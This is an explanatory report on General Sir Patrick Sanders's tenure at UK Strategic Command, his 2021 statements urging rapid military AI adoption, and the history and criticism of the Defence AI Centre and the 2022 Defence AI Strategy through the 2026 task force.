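# Patrick Sanders, the Defence AI Centre and the 2022 UK Defence AI Strategy

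## Who was Patrick Sanders, and what was Strategic Command responsible for?

General Sir Patrick Sanders is a retired British Army officer who led the United Kingdom's Strategic Command from 2019 to 2022 and then headed the Army, as Chief of the General Staff, until 2024. Strategic Command was responsible for capabilities shared by the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force, including intelligence, special forces, cyber operations, computer networks and the headquarters for operations overseas. While Sanders led it, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) worked on the Defence AI Centre, a focal point for research and development in artificial intelligence (AI), and on the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The MOD published the strategy on 15 June 2022 together with "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", a policy statement on using AI safely, legally and ethically.

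Sanders had changed jobs by that date. His responsibility for either project depends partly on timing and partly on how the MOD divides authority between its commands and its centre.

### Posts and handover dates

Sanders came to the command as an infantryman, through a series of non-technical roles. According to his official biography, *General Sir Patrick Sanders KCB CBE DSO ADC Gen*, he joined the Royal Green Jackets in 1986, commanded on operations in Northern Ireland, Kosovo, Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan, and rose through an armoured brigade and a division to lead the Field Army.

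Sanders took over on 6 May 2019, according to the London Gazette (2019), the government's official journal. The organisation was then still called Joint Forces Command; the MOD renamed it Strategic Command that December. Sir James (Jim) Hockenhull, until then Chief of Defence Intelligence, succeeded him on 23 May 2022, and Sanders became Chief of the General Staff on 12 June (London Gazette, 2022).

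When the strategy appeared, Hockenhull had led Strategic Command for 23 days and Sanders had run the Army for three days. Sanders therefore did not issue the strategy as the commander responsible for it. It is still unclear who shaped the text, because a department drafts such a document over many months.

General Sir Roland Walker succeeded Sanders as head of the Army on 16 June 2024, according to the London Gazette (2024). Sanders left the MOD that December, and the Civil Service Commission's *Sanders, Patrick* also records a later post as strategic adviser to the defence company STARK, announced in October 2025. Strategic Command, which he had previously led, became Cyber & Specialist Operations Command on 1 September 2025 (Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, 2025).

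### What the command contained

Lord Levene recommended a shared command in a 2011 report on defence reform, and the MOD set up Joint Forces Command the next year. In 2018 the Chief of the Defence Staff (the professional head of the armed forces), General Sir Nick Carter, and the MOD's most senior civil servant, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, ordered a review of it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Forces Command to Strategic Command, the journey* (2019), the reviewers wanted the command to lead the MOD in cyberspace, develop capabilities that cut across land, sea, air, cyber and space, and lead for defence in "the information environment". The command took the name Strategic Command along with this larger role.

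Sanders gave his own account of the organisation in March 2021, in an article titled *Regaining the initiative*. From its headquarters at Northwood, he wrote, Strategic Command brought together "everything that integrates the armed forces". He listed information-age technologies, cyberspace, space (a responsibility shared with the RAF), intelligence, special forces, the staff who design future forces, and the support base underneath it all. A plainer inventory comes from the Ministry of Defence's *How Defence Works* (2020), a guide for lay readers. Besides the commander's own staff, it has these major parts:

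- the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which plans and runs operations overseas;
- Joint Force Development, which handles concepts, doctrine, education, exercises and experiments;
- Defence Intelligence;
- Defence Digital, the MOD's information technology organisation;
- Defence Medical Services;
- Defence Support, which deals with logistics;
- Special Forces.

The total came to 11 top-level organisations and more than 23,000 people, by the count of UK Strategic Command (2020).

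Defence Digital was the part of Strategic Command that matters most for AI. Sanders's article does not mention it by name, but the MOD's guide describes it as "positioned within Strategic Command". Its head, the Chief Information Officer, reported to both the Permanent Secretary (the senior civil servant) and the Commander of Strategic Command. The MOD listed it both as part of Sanders's command and as one of the twelve "enabling organisations" that provide services to the whole of defence. It designed, bought and ran information systems, and gave direction on digital technology to the rest of the department, including the other services.

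That double reporting line makes it harder to say how much credit Sanders deserves for what Defence Digital built while he was commander. Defence Digital was part of his command, but he shared authority over it with a civil servant in Whitehall. Hockenhull (2023), in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*, still listed it among the command's organisations more than a year after the handover.

### Commands and Head Office

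Strategic Command was one of four military commands, alongside the Navy, Army and Air Force, under the Ministry of Defence's Head Office. Head Office sets policy and strategy, allocates the budget and checks results, which the ministry calls "directing". The commands "generate", meaning they use their share of the budget to produce trained people and working equipment. Each year Head Office and each command agree a Command Plan, a kind of contract for what the command will deliver, and every quarter the Permanent Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Staff review the command's progress.

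For AI, Head Office decides policy, such as the conditions under which British forces may use a weapon that picks its own targets. Sanders's job was to build capability, which a command can do by hiring data scientists and giving them computers, data and problems to work on.

The boundary was not strict, and senior people in Strategic Command routinely advised on policy. The Director General Joint Force Development advised on how the armed forces might develop up to 30 years ahead, and the Chief Information Officer advised on his own field. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published a report on the command's first conference, held in February 2020. According to the report, *Strategic Command Inaugural Conference*, it was unclear what authority the new command would have alongside Head Office in engaging the public or in the "Fusion Doctrine", the government's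 scheme for coordinating national security across departments.

A command could therefore help shape a policy that Head Office owned. Evidence that Sanders's staff advised on AI policy would be evidence only of influence.

### Multi-domain integration

The command's biggest new duty was multi-domain integration. A domain is an arena in which forces operate, and British doctrine counted five: sea, land, air, space, and a fifth made up of cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Armed forces have long run "joint" operations, in which ships, troops and aircraft support one another. The Ministry of Defence's concept note *Multi-Domain Integration* (2020) sets out the British version of the idea, starting from the view that "joint is no longer enough". It defines the aim as arranging military capabilities, together with allies and the other instruments of national power, so that they can sense,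 understand and "orchestrate effects" at the best tempo across all the domains. An effect can be anything done to an adversary, from a missile strike to a disabled network.

Sanders illustrated this in his March 2021 article with the example of a single soldier on a battlefield. The soldier draws simultaneously on space surveillance, cyber defences and other sensors, works out what response is needed, and orders it. The response might be an attack by a swarm of drones or a long-range strike from a ship or aircraft.

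The satellite picture must get from the people who run the satellite to a soldier in a different service, often across systems with different levels of secrecy. A person or program must find the relevant part of it in a very large flow of data. The ship must receive the target's position in a form its systems can read, over a network the enemy is trying to break, and all this must happen before the target moves. Each step is a problem of data, software or communications, and a failure at any of them can make the whole operation fail, even if the ship and the drones are excellent.

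This is why Strategic Command, led by an infantryman, cared so much about computing. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, delivered at a London arms fair, Sanders (2021) said that battlefield advantage would come from sensing, understanding and acting across domains faster than the enemy, and no longer from platforms (ships, aircraft and vehicles). The force would be "software defined, hardware enabled". Its foundation was to be the Digital Backbone, which Defence Digital was building and which would combine networks, shared data, and cloud computing at several levels of classification. New software would come through the Digital Foundry, a network of software, data and AI teams that Defence Digital led.

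UK Strategic Command saw AI as a way to cope with the volume of information. *The Strategic Command Strategy*, which has a foreword by Sanders, uses Russia's 2015 intervention in Syria as its worked example. Russia fired cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea, placed submarines in the eastern Mediterranean, built up air defences across Syria, tried out new drones and ran an influence campaign, all as parts of one plan. The command wrote that to compete, Britain would need, among other things, to use secret and openly available information faster, with the help of AI and machine learning. It also listed setting up the Defence AI Centre among its key activities.

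Much of this was aspiration. Sanders said the soldier in his example "will be able to" do these things, not that anyone could in 2021. The concept note said more bluntly that its vision was "not possible with current means". At the time, the command could point to more modest work, such as the cyber protection it was providing for the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth on her deployment that year. Britain has since adopted NATO's related concept of multi-domain operations and archived its own note.

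The command was also limited in what it could do by itself. The Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Command Annual Conference 2021* (2021) reports that Carter told the conference the chiefs had "charged" Strategic Command with responsibility for integration. But most of the ships, aircraft and regiments it was meant to integrate belonged to the other three commands, which had their own chiefs and budgets. Sanders therefore had a mandate to persuade them and set standards, but less power to compel them. The command's strategy accordingly asks for the support of the whole of defence.

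### The Integrated Review and the meaning of "AI"

The government's wider plan for these years was the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published in March 2021. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) followed it on 22 March with the Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a Competitive Age*, which dealt with what the review meant for the armed forces. Strategic Command was to be "at the heart" of their modernisation, according to the MOD's *The Defence Command Paper sets out the future for our armed forces*. Sanders's article, published shortly before the review, welcomed the £24.1 billion increase in defence spending that accompanied these plans.

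He had some part in this plan. In the Ministry of Defence's announcement of his promotion to head the Army, *General Sir Patrick Sanders appointed new Chief of the General Staff*, the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, credited him with "a key role" in developing and shaping both documents. Such praise is customary, and it concerned threats from cyber and "greyzone" warfare (hostile acts short of open war). Wallace did not mention AI. Nor did Sanders when he told the 2021 conference which of his priorities had ended up at the centre of the review. He named cyber, intelligence, special operations and multi-domain integration. The command's early priorities treated AI as a tool for other jobs, and the Ministry of Defence's account of the previous year's conference, *Inaugural Strategic Command RUSI Conference* (2020), includes it among the "disruptive technologies" to harness in the cyber domain.

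The MOD defines AI broadly. The Defence AI Strategy describes it as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines perform tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn the task from data. This includes a program that sorts satellite photographs as well as one that steers a drone. A system does not have to be a weapon or act on its own to count as AI. Sanders spoke more narrowly in his September 2021 speech, specifying "narrow AI at this stage", meaning systems built for particular tasks. His examples included intelligence processing, decision support, autonomous systems and swarms.

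### Timeline, 2019 to June 2022

- 6 May 2019: Sanders becomes Commander of Joint Forces Command.
- 9 December 2019: The MOD announces the command's new name, Strategic Command.
- 18 February 2020: Strategic Command holds its first conference.
- November 2020: The MOD issues its concept note on multi-domain integration.
- 13 March 2021: Sanders's article "Regaining the initiative" appears.
- March 2021: The government publishes the Integrated Review.
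- 22 March 2021: The MOD publishes the Defence Command Paper.
- 14 September 2021: Sanders speaks at the DSEI arms fair.
- By 25 November 2021: Strategic Command publishes its own strategy, as Reuter (2021), in *Clear-eyed and looking ahead*, notes.
- 24 February 2022: The MOD names Sanders as the next Chief of the General Staff.
- 29 April 2022: The MOD names Hockenhull as the next Commander of Strategic Command.
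- 23 May 2022: Hockenhull takes command.
- 12 June 2022: Sanders becomes Chief of the General Staff.
- 15 June 2022: The MOD publishes the Defence AI Strategy and "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible".

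## What did Sanders say about adopting AI quickly, and about its risks?

Sanders made his public case for military AI in 2021, in a newspaper article, an interview and two speeches. He nearly always described the danger as Britain adopting AI too slowly, and said much less about what might go wrong with British systems once the armed forces had them.

### Four statements in 2021

Sanders's article of 13 March, "Regaining the initiative", also ran in The Times, according to Chinascope. He began it with a night in Basra in 2007, when a bomb had just hit four soldiers and he feared that his force had lost the initiative. He wrote that Britain now risked losing it too. Britain had drained its strength in wars such as Iraq while China and Russia pursued their own interests, and both were now "gaining a decisive advantage in information age military technologies". The article mentioned AI only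 three times, and briefly. Sanders listed it among the fields in which Britain would strengthen its advantage, promised to deliver the AI centre that the Prime Minister wanted, and said AI would help British forces decide and act faster, which he thought would deter opponents.

In May, Sanders told the Telegraph that "of all the new technologies, the one ring to rule them all is AI," and that it would be "mad" for Britain not to try to lead in it. As an example, he said a computer could search gigabytes of data for a disturbance on a road where there had been none before, leaving soldiers free for more valuable work. The quotations are taken from *AI is the ‘one ring to rule them all’* (2021), a report on the interview published on 24 May by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the paraphrase around them is RT's.

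He made his fullest argument on 26 May, when he opened Strategic Command's annual conference. The programme, RUSI's *UK Strategic Command Conference 2021* (2021), lists Palantir and Adarga, two companies that sell AI software, among the sponsors. He announced the Defence AI Centre and the coming strategy, and described a "technological tsunami" in which AI mattered most because it would speed up all the other technologies. According to Army Technology, a trade publication, he said that AI would cut the time for decisions from minutes to seconds and expand the scale of attacks. He said human operators could not hold off AI-enabled cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles "without the assistance of AI-enabled machines". He repeated the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, that facing an AI-enabled opponent without AI was an "invitation to disaster".

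In the same speech, Sanders called for a "two-speed" purchasing system that suited software and had a "greater appetite for risk", the technology news site The Stack reported.

At the DSEI arms fair on 14 September, Sanders made the case to industry for adopting AI quickly. He spent longer on China, which had declared its ambition to dominate AI, robotics and quantum technology. He said its army now thought that information systems decided wars, and that opponents would gain a decisive advantage unless Britain competed with more urgency. He also argued on economic grounds that military investment in AI would grow together with AI in other sectors and help make Britain a "superpower" in science and technology.

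Put together, these statements make one argument:

1. Rival states, above all China and Russia, are investing in military AI.
2. AI shortens the time for military decisions from minutes to seconds.
3. People without AI cannot defend against attacks at that speed.
4. The country that moves first takes all the advantage.
5. Britain must therefore adopt AI "at scale" across defence, accept more risk when it buys technology, and recruit far more technical staff.

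### Does the argument hold?

Sanders had good evidence of what Britain's rivals intended, in China's published industrial plan and Vladimir Putin's remark that the nation leading in AI would rule the world. Neither shows that China or Russia was close to a decisive advantage. In March he said both countries were already gaining one, but in September he said they would gain one if Britain failed to compete. He also tended to treat the two as a pair, although they were in very different positions. The 2019 index of national AI strength that he discussed at the RUSI conference put Britain third, behind the United States and China and ahead of Russia.

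Whether Sanders's claim about minutes and seconds holds depends on which decisions he meant. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and a computer can track more missiles than a person can. A commander deciding whether to launch an offensive rarely faces such a deadline, and has to judge what the enemy wants and how the enemy will react. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, whose title refers to the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, argues that AI cannot reliably complement people in this kind of judgement, let alone replace them, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. A critic of Sanders doesn't need the first of those claims, because even if AI does help commanders understand a situation, he gave no reason why they should have to do so in seconds.

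It is hard to dispute that people need machines to defend against missiles and swarms, and the idea was hardly new. Sengupta's *British military facing modern-day ‘blitz’ with 60 cyber attacks a day* reported that in 2020 Sanders had described about 60 hostile cyber incidents a day against the armed forces that required active intervention, while automatic systems dealt with many others. The open question was how much more of the defending to give to machines, and to which ones.

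Part of what Sanders said about cyber attacks has since happened. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, much as he had expected. But the centre did not think them novel, and it judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. So an organisation that installs its updates promptly and controls who can log in may stop most such attacks without any AI of its own. This counts against the blanket claim that nobody can defend against AI-enabled cyber attacks without AI, though armed forces may still need it, since a hostile state might well save its best methods for a war.

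The weakest part of Sanders's argument is his claim about moving first. He told the RUSI conference that Britain's third place hid how far it trailed the leaders, and that in this contest the winner takes all and "first-mover advantage is everything". The press reports, the March article and the DSEI speech contain no argument for this. Taken literally, it also undercuts his case for hurrying, because a country in a distant third place is not going to be the first mover, and if the winner takes everything, hurrying to come third achieves little. He might have answered with a more limited claim, that Britain would share in an American lead or that it could still be first in some particular use of AI.

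Evidence from Ukraine, however, suggests that a lead in drone technology does not last long. Ulrike Franke, a specialist in drone warfare, told an Oxford audience that the enemy captures any new technology and copies it very quickly, according to the University of Oxford's *War of the Drones*. Even a cardboard drone that was supposed to be invisible did not break the deadlock. She called drones the opposite of a nuclear capability because any state, and even civilians, can buy and build them. A lead in AI might last longer where it depends on scarce computing power or secret data, which an enemy can't capture on the battlefield, but Sanders did not make that distinction.

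Someone could accept all of Sanders's premises and still stop well short of adopting AI across defence. Speed is a reason to automate defences against missiles, drone swarms and some cyber attacks, but it has little bearing on software that forecasts demand for spare parts or sorts personnel files, or on most intelligence analysis. Sanders also argued for wider use because of the volume of data. His example of the disturbance on the road supports this second argument. The computer helps there because nobody has time to look through all the pictures, and it would still help if it took an hour. This argument is less dramatic and probably better, but it has to be made separately for each use, with some evidence that the software finds what it should.

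Later evidence from Ukraine supports his call for faster procurement. Ukrainian forces update their drone software every week and their hardware every few weeks, a pace that no Western purchasing system matches, according to RUSI's *The Future of War*, a September 2026 podcast with the retired American general David Petraeus. Constant updating also fits Franke's account better than a race with one winner does, because if opponents copy everything, the side that keeps changing its software stays ahead. Sanders wanted a greater appetite for risk but was vague about which risk he meant. Accepting that some projects will fail and waste money is different from accepting that a system may reach soldiers before anyone has tested it properly, and a rush to buy can easily turn the first risk into the second.

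Recruitment is the part of Sanders's programme that depends least on the argument for speed. His proposals would be sensible even if nobody were racing, because the forces need technical specialists to test AI and reject it when it doesn't work, as well as to bring it in. At DSEI he wanted computer scientists, data engineers and cyber operators to have the same status as the "traditional warrior elite", and coding to count as a core skill alongside handling a weapon. He said he had "more need of Q", the inventor in the James Bond stories, than of 007. Britain had too few graduates in science and engineering, he said, so the forces would need larger and more varied reserves and an easier flow of people to and from industry. To show how far the forces had fallen behind commercial technology, he said the processor in a self-driving car had 800 times the power of the best one on any military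 platform, the one in the F-35 fighter.

### Human control and what he left out

Sanders's most direct remarks on ethics come from the Telegraph interview. There was "a lot of concern out there about killer robots and ethics", he said in RT's report, but the real use of AI was to support humans and "to be under command of humans". Machine and soldier would form a team in which the humans had "the whip hand". (An archived copy of the RT article lacks the "killer robots" quotation, though its headline has the phrase.)

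According to RT's paraphrase, he supported this by distinguishing narrow AI, which relies on humans, from general AI, which makes its own decisions and so raises ethical questions. The terms don't usually mean this. A narrow system performs one task, but that task can be choosing and attacking targets with no human involved. RT may have introduced the confusion, but Sanders's own list at DSEI included autonomous systems and swarming among the uses of narrow AI, so a system does not stay under human command just because it is narrow.

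The interview is also in tension with the speech he gave that same week. On 26 May he said that the best human operator could not cope with machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second. If so, a human could not examine and approve each response to them either. People could instead set limits beforehand, such as where a defensive system may fire, for how long, and at what. "The whip hand" would then mean control over those limits and not over every shot. In the quotations that RT and the trade press published, Sanders did not say which kind of control he meant, though most of the ethical question about an automated weapon depends on it.

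RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper on the use of AI in military command, warns that more human oversight will not by itself prevent misuse, including inadvertent misuse. An officer with a few seconds to judge a machine's advice may simply accept it. Sanders's assurance covers who is formally in charge, but not whether that person has the time and information to disagree.

In his DSEI speech in September, Sanders did not repeat the assurance or mention human control. Nor did he discuss any risk from Britain's own AI, such as a wrongly identified target, software that an enemy has deceived, or the question of who answers for a mistake. He mentioned escalation and miscalculation, but blamed them on the risk-taking of autocratic governments. He did not consider that two automated forces reacting to each other in seconds might escalate a crisis that neither government wanted.

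The occasion partly explains this. He was asking an arms fair audience for help, in a speech where he said there was no time to do justice to AI. He had also talked about norms of behaviour and respect for international law in late 2020, at Chatham House's *Digital Competition*, an event on cyber operations. But neither the March article nor the DSEI speech has anything comparable on AI, and both were prepared texts that the ministry published. By contrast, according to Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, his successor, Hockenhull, praised AI in a later interview for helping analysts to identify targets quickly and accurately, and also warned against compromising morals.

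Critics have since focused on these gaps. In October 2026, Overton (2026) argued in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt as Britain speeds up its adoption of AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) made a similar complaint about the new government's plans that month in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Sanders can hardly be blamed for choices ministers made five years after he spoke, but his 2021 statements do little to address these criticisms.

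### As head of the Army, and the missing phrase

As head of the Army, Sanders (2023) told the arms fair in *General Sir Patrick Sanders DSEI 2023 Keynote Speech* that the Army already had its own AI centre and more than 25 projects under way. One of them, Zodiac, had just reached a prototype contract and was meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and acting against it. He also said that an Army team could now check data sets and test companies' models against ones the Army had trained itself. This safeguard was more specific than anything he had said about safety in 2021.

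Sanders also said that pilot error accounted for 40% of drone losses in Ukraine, and that when jamming made automation fail, the pilot's skill decided the outcome. He used the 40% figure to argue for better training, though it could also be a reason to automate more. His argument suggests that the war had made him more cautious about machines that depend on a clear signal, or at least more interested in what soldiers do when the machines stop working.

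Sanders has made no known substantial remarks on AI since he retired. The summary of his main newspaper interview, The Telegraph's *Prepare for war with Russia by 2030* (2025), mentions Iran, air defence and troop cuts, but not AI.

Sanders is not known to have used the phrase "ambitious, safe and responsible" himself. It does not appear in the March 2021 article, either DSEI speech, or anything the press quoted from the RUSI speech and the Telegraph interview. Its absence in 2021 proves little, since the policy of that name came out only in June 2022. The closest he is known to have come was in September 2023, when the policy had been official for over a year. He said then that the Army's approach to data would define its ability to adopt AI at pace and scale "in a human centric, trusted and responsible manner".

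## Who created the Defence AI Centre, and what was Strategic Command's part?

Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, announced the centre to the House of Commons on 19 November 2020, in his *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review* (2020). He said "we will establish a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence", and listed it with a new RAF Space Command and another £1.5 billion for military research. He did not say what the centre would do, who would run it or when it would open.

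The government may not yet have decided what kind of body it wanted. It promised "a new agency" in *PM to announce largest military investment in 30 years*, a press release previewing the speech. A Whitehall agency normally has its own chief executive and accounts, but the MOD went on to build something much looser, a team shared between three existing organisations.

It is harder to say who had the idea. Sanders credited Johnson in March 2021, promising to deliver "the PM's vision of an AI Centre". But a serving general would probably write that about any prime minister's announcement, and prime ministers often get such proposals from their departments. Someone in the MOD, possibly in Strategic Command, may have suggested the centre first. Johnson's speech also contains an early version of the networked-soldier example that Sanders used four months later. Sanders may have borrowed it from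 Johnson, or both may have used the same briefing.

### From announcement to opening

The government first described the centre's work in March 2021, in the Ministry of Defence's command paper *Defence in a competitive age*. The paper called the new body a "Defence Centre for Artificial Intelligence" and the "nucleus" of AI development "from the battlespace to the back office". The centre would work on data management, build common platforms and toolkits, test new systems and eventually deliver software that the forces could use on a large scale.

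The paper's passage on AI does not mention Strategic Command, but the Ministry of Defence said in a summary on 23 March that the command, through Defence Digital, would help to modernise defence by creating "an artificial intelligence centre of excellence" as part of the Digital Foundry.

In his speech to the RUSI conference on 26 May, Sanders said Strategic Command's work on AI would begin with "the establishment of a Defence AI centre this year". The Stack paraphrased this deadline as "this summer", but it quoted him as saying "this year", and Army Technology reported the same timing.

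When the centre opened in 2022, The Stack's *The Ministry of Defence now has a dedicated AI centre operational* wrongly reported that Sanders had been the first to discuss it publicly, in that May speech. Johnson had announced it to Parliament six months before the speech, and both the command paper and Sanders's own article had mentioned it in March. The error makes Sanders look like the centre's originator, when the public record shows that he promised to deliver something the Prime Minister had already announced.

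In September 2021 Sanders told the DSEI arms fair about the Digital Foundry but did not mention the Defence AI Centre. The centre reached initial operating capability, the point at which a new organisation can first do part of its job, in April 2022, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). That was about four months after Sanders's deadline and only weeks before he handed over command to Hockenhull.

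The centre made its public debut in late July 2022, when Defence Digital declared it "now operational" in a blog post, *The Defence AI Centre*. Defence Digital did not explain what had changed since April, but the publicity was most likely delayed until after the strategy came out in June. The centre started work under Sanders, although the July date would place its opening under Hockenhull.

### Who worked in it, and who answered to Sanders

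The centre was part of the Digital Foundry, which the MOD described as a "federated ecosystem", meaning that teams stayed in their own organisations and shared tools, data and methods. Defence Digital led the Foundry, with partners in military research, the national security agencies, industry and universities. The Foundry and the centre were meant to give programmers reliable data, somewhere secure to write and test code, and a way to deploy finished software quickly.

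Three organisations supplied the centre's expertise:

- Defence Digital, which was part of Strategic Command;
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research laboratory;
- the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support, the MOD's procurement organisation.

Dstl, the Future Capability Group and Defence Digital covered different stages of a project's life. Dstl led on research and on demonstrating techniques not yet ready for service, which the MOD called "AI Next". The centre was also supposed to speed up "AI Now", mature technology that could reach users quickly with little adaptation. The Future Capability Group explored new equipment, and Defence Digital provided the networks and software teams. The MOD's diagram shows a headquarters in the middle, next to two units labelled "DAIC Ops Digital & Robotics" and "DAIC-X", but no explanation of either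 label accompanies it.

Sanders's formal power over the centre was limited to shared control of Defence Digital, one of its three parent organisations. The head of Defence Digital reported to both him and the Permanent Secretary. Sanders had no authority over Dstl's scientists or the procurement staff. Defence Digital was probably the most important of the three parents, since it led the Foundry and was building the infrastructure on which AI software would run. Head Office was responsible for policy on how the forces could use AI.

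Strategic Command also did AI work outside the centre. Defence Intelligence ran a Military Data Science programme that gave service personnel postgraduate training and expert mentors, and had them work on intelligence problems with open-source algorithms, including during operations. In March 2021 the MOD gave the command, through Defence Intelligence, the lead in applying AI to such work. As commander, Sanders had more control over this work than over the centre, which he shared with the MOD's scientists and buyers.

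The similarly named Defence Centre for AI Research is a separate venture with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It studies underlying problems, such as how to train machines on very little data and where AI models reach their limits. It was funded through the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research*, so it should not count as Strategic Command's work.

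### Champion, enable, innovate

One of the three functions the MOD gave the Defence AI Centre was to "champion" AI, which meant persuading the rest of defence to use it and spreading knowledge of how to do so. The centre began this work in May 2022 with a "Show and Tell" session, where teams presented their AI projects and exchanged advice on running them. It later held DAIC Connect, an event to help smaller companies work with the MOD.

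It also ran an annual AI Fest. In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Paul Lincoln, the MOD's Second Permanent Secretary, told MPs that the last one had attracted 1,000 delegates from 20 or 30 countries and that the centre was in contact with about 500 companies. He said the festival was in its fifth year, so it must be older than the centre.

To "enable" meant providing common services, so that each part of defence did not have to buy or build its own. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command, told the same hearing in March 2024 that teams with an urgent mission were tempted to buy their own cloud computing and tools because it was quicker, but that the MOD then risked paying for the same thing many times. The centre also helped developers find data, for example by directing them to public datasets that resembled the military's own,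 while the wider MOD gave them access to more than 60 of its datasets, about a million gigabytes in all.

The centre also published guidance in February 2024, its first Defence AI Playbook, which set out promising uses of AI such as predicting when spare parts will fail and detecting objects in satellite images. The MOD had promised a playbook in the strategy 20 months earlier.

To "innovate" meant developing AI projects and spreading the successful ones across the forces. At the May 2022 session, teams discussed using AI to help drones navigate more covertly towards a target. They also discussed work on uncrewed ground vehicles and language software. The centre is unlikely to have started these projects, because it had reached initial operating capability only the month before. The MOD already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes, and it wanted the centre to begin by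 getting more out of existing work. The centre says its later activities include a hackathon with robot dogs and AI trials under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.

It is hard to tell how much of this reached the front line. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the March 2024 hearing, said witnesses had described a "say-do" gap between the MOD's rhetoric and reality. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, admitted that some results were hard to measure. His best example was AI that kept more of the Navy's Wildcat helicopters flying by helping to maintain them, but he did not credit the centre with it.

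The centre's size is also unclear. In the strategy, the MOD wrote of building a "critical mass of expertise" there but gave no headcount or budget for this. Larger sums cited in discussions of military AI don't show the centre's budget. For example, Cartlidge told the MPs that the £4.5 billion in the government's drone strategy was for buying drones and was not an AI budget. Since the centre drew its core team from three organisations, some of its costs may also appear in those organisations' accounts. Without a headcount and budget, nobody outside the MOD can judge how much the centre achieved with its resources.

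### The Defence Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinises the MOD, gave the centre a mixed review in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, published on 10 January 2025. It welcomed the centre as a point of contact for industry. Phil Morris of Palantir, an American software company, thought the centre had made "significant strides", and the trade association techUK said it communicated the MOD's priorities clearly. Both speak for companies with an interest in good relations with the MOD, so their complaints are more telling than their praise.

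One of these complaints concerned the centre's authority. The strategy had called it the MOD's "technical coherence authority", which suggests some power to set standards. The Army, Navy and Air Force also had their own AI centres. When the inquiry that opened in December 2023 took evidence, techUK, an association representing the technology industry, still did not know how these related to the Defence AI Centre or whether it could make them follow a common approach.

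The Committee concluded that the centre had "limited scope" to influence the adoption of AI across defence, and pointed to the rank of its head. Air Commodore David Rowland, who led it when it opened, held a one-star rank, the lowest at the level of generals and admirals, while Sanders held a four-star rank.

A one-star officer would struggle to overrule the head of the Navy. But the 2022 strategy left most AI projects to the individual commands and equipment programmes, so even a more senior officer would have had to persuade them to spend their budgets differently. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, warned the inquiry that putting one official in charge of AI would produce "a lot of conferences" and little working technology. He wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to take responsibility, because that officer could make the three services build towards the same plan.

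The Committee agreed with him. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the forces, including their use of AI, and that Strategic Command make sure the services' AI systems worked together. The strategy had already given the command much the same job. Some witnesses were unsure where the centre was, or even whether it had a physical presence. The Committee recommended that the MOD give the centre its own premises, and that the centre host people on attachment from the forces and arrange placements with industry.

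Lewell-Buck presented the findings to the Commons three days later (Hansard, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The Committee published the government's reply in April as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The MOD later followed one important part of the Committee's advice by giving the Chief of the Defence Staff a direct role in delivering AI.

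### The Strategic Defence Review and the 2026 task force

The new Labour government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 presented AI as part of preparing the forces for war. By the Ministry of Defence's summary, it held that innovations in AI and digital warfare would be key to making them stronger and safer. On 10 June 2026, the MOD's leaders cited the Review when they announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or TF RAID, in a letter to everyone in defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). John Healey, the Defence Secretary, signed it with four senior colleagues. They gave the task force four jobs:

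- combining intelligence from many sources and processing it quickly;
- building a live picture of the electromagnetic environment, so that forces can operate despite jamming;
- automating parts of military planning;
- fielding swarms of uncrewed systems that use AI.

Intelligence and operational planning were central to Strategic Command when Sanders led it. The planning work was to start in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which he had overseen.

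Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, explained the arrangement the same day in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). The task force reports directly to him. It can bypass the standard recruitment process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. He said it had already sped up the delivery of AI models for detecting things underwater.

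The MOD had planned something similar for the Defence AI Centre, saying in 2022 that the centre would have "policy freedoms" to copy the working methods of technology companies. Four years later, it gave a new body stronger freedoms and a direct line to the top of the armed forces. Perhaps the centre never received enough freedom, or perhaps the MOD had come to see it as a source of advice and shared services and wanted a different kind of team to deliver equipment quickly. Either way, the leadership did not think the existing arrangements were fast enough.

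The letter does not mention the centre, though it promises a "clear pipeline" for making successful local experiments available across defence, which is very close to what "innovate" was supposed to mean in 2022. Knighton was kinder in his speech, and praised the "exceptional experts" at Dstl and the centre for laying the foundations. But his examples of AI in use came from the commands, including an Army project in Estonia that helps soldiers make decisions faster, and he said such uses were still "small scale and to some extent experimental".

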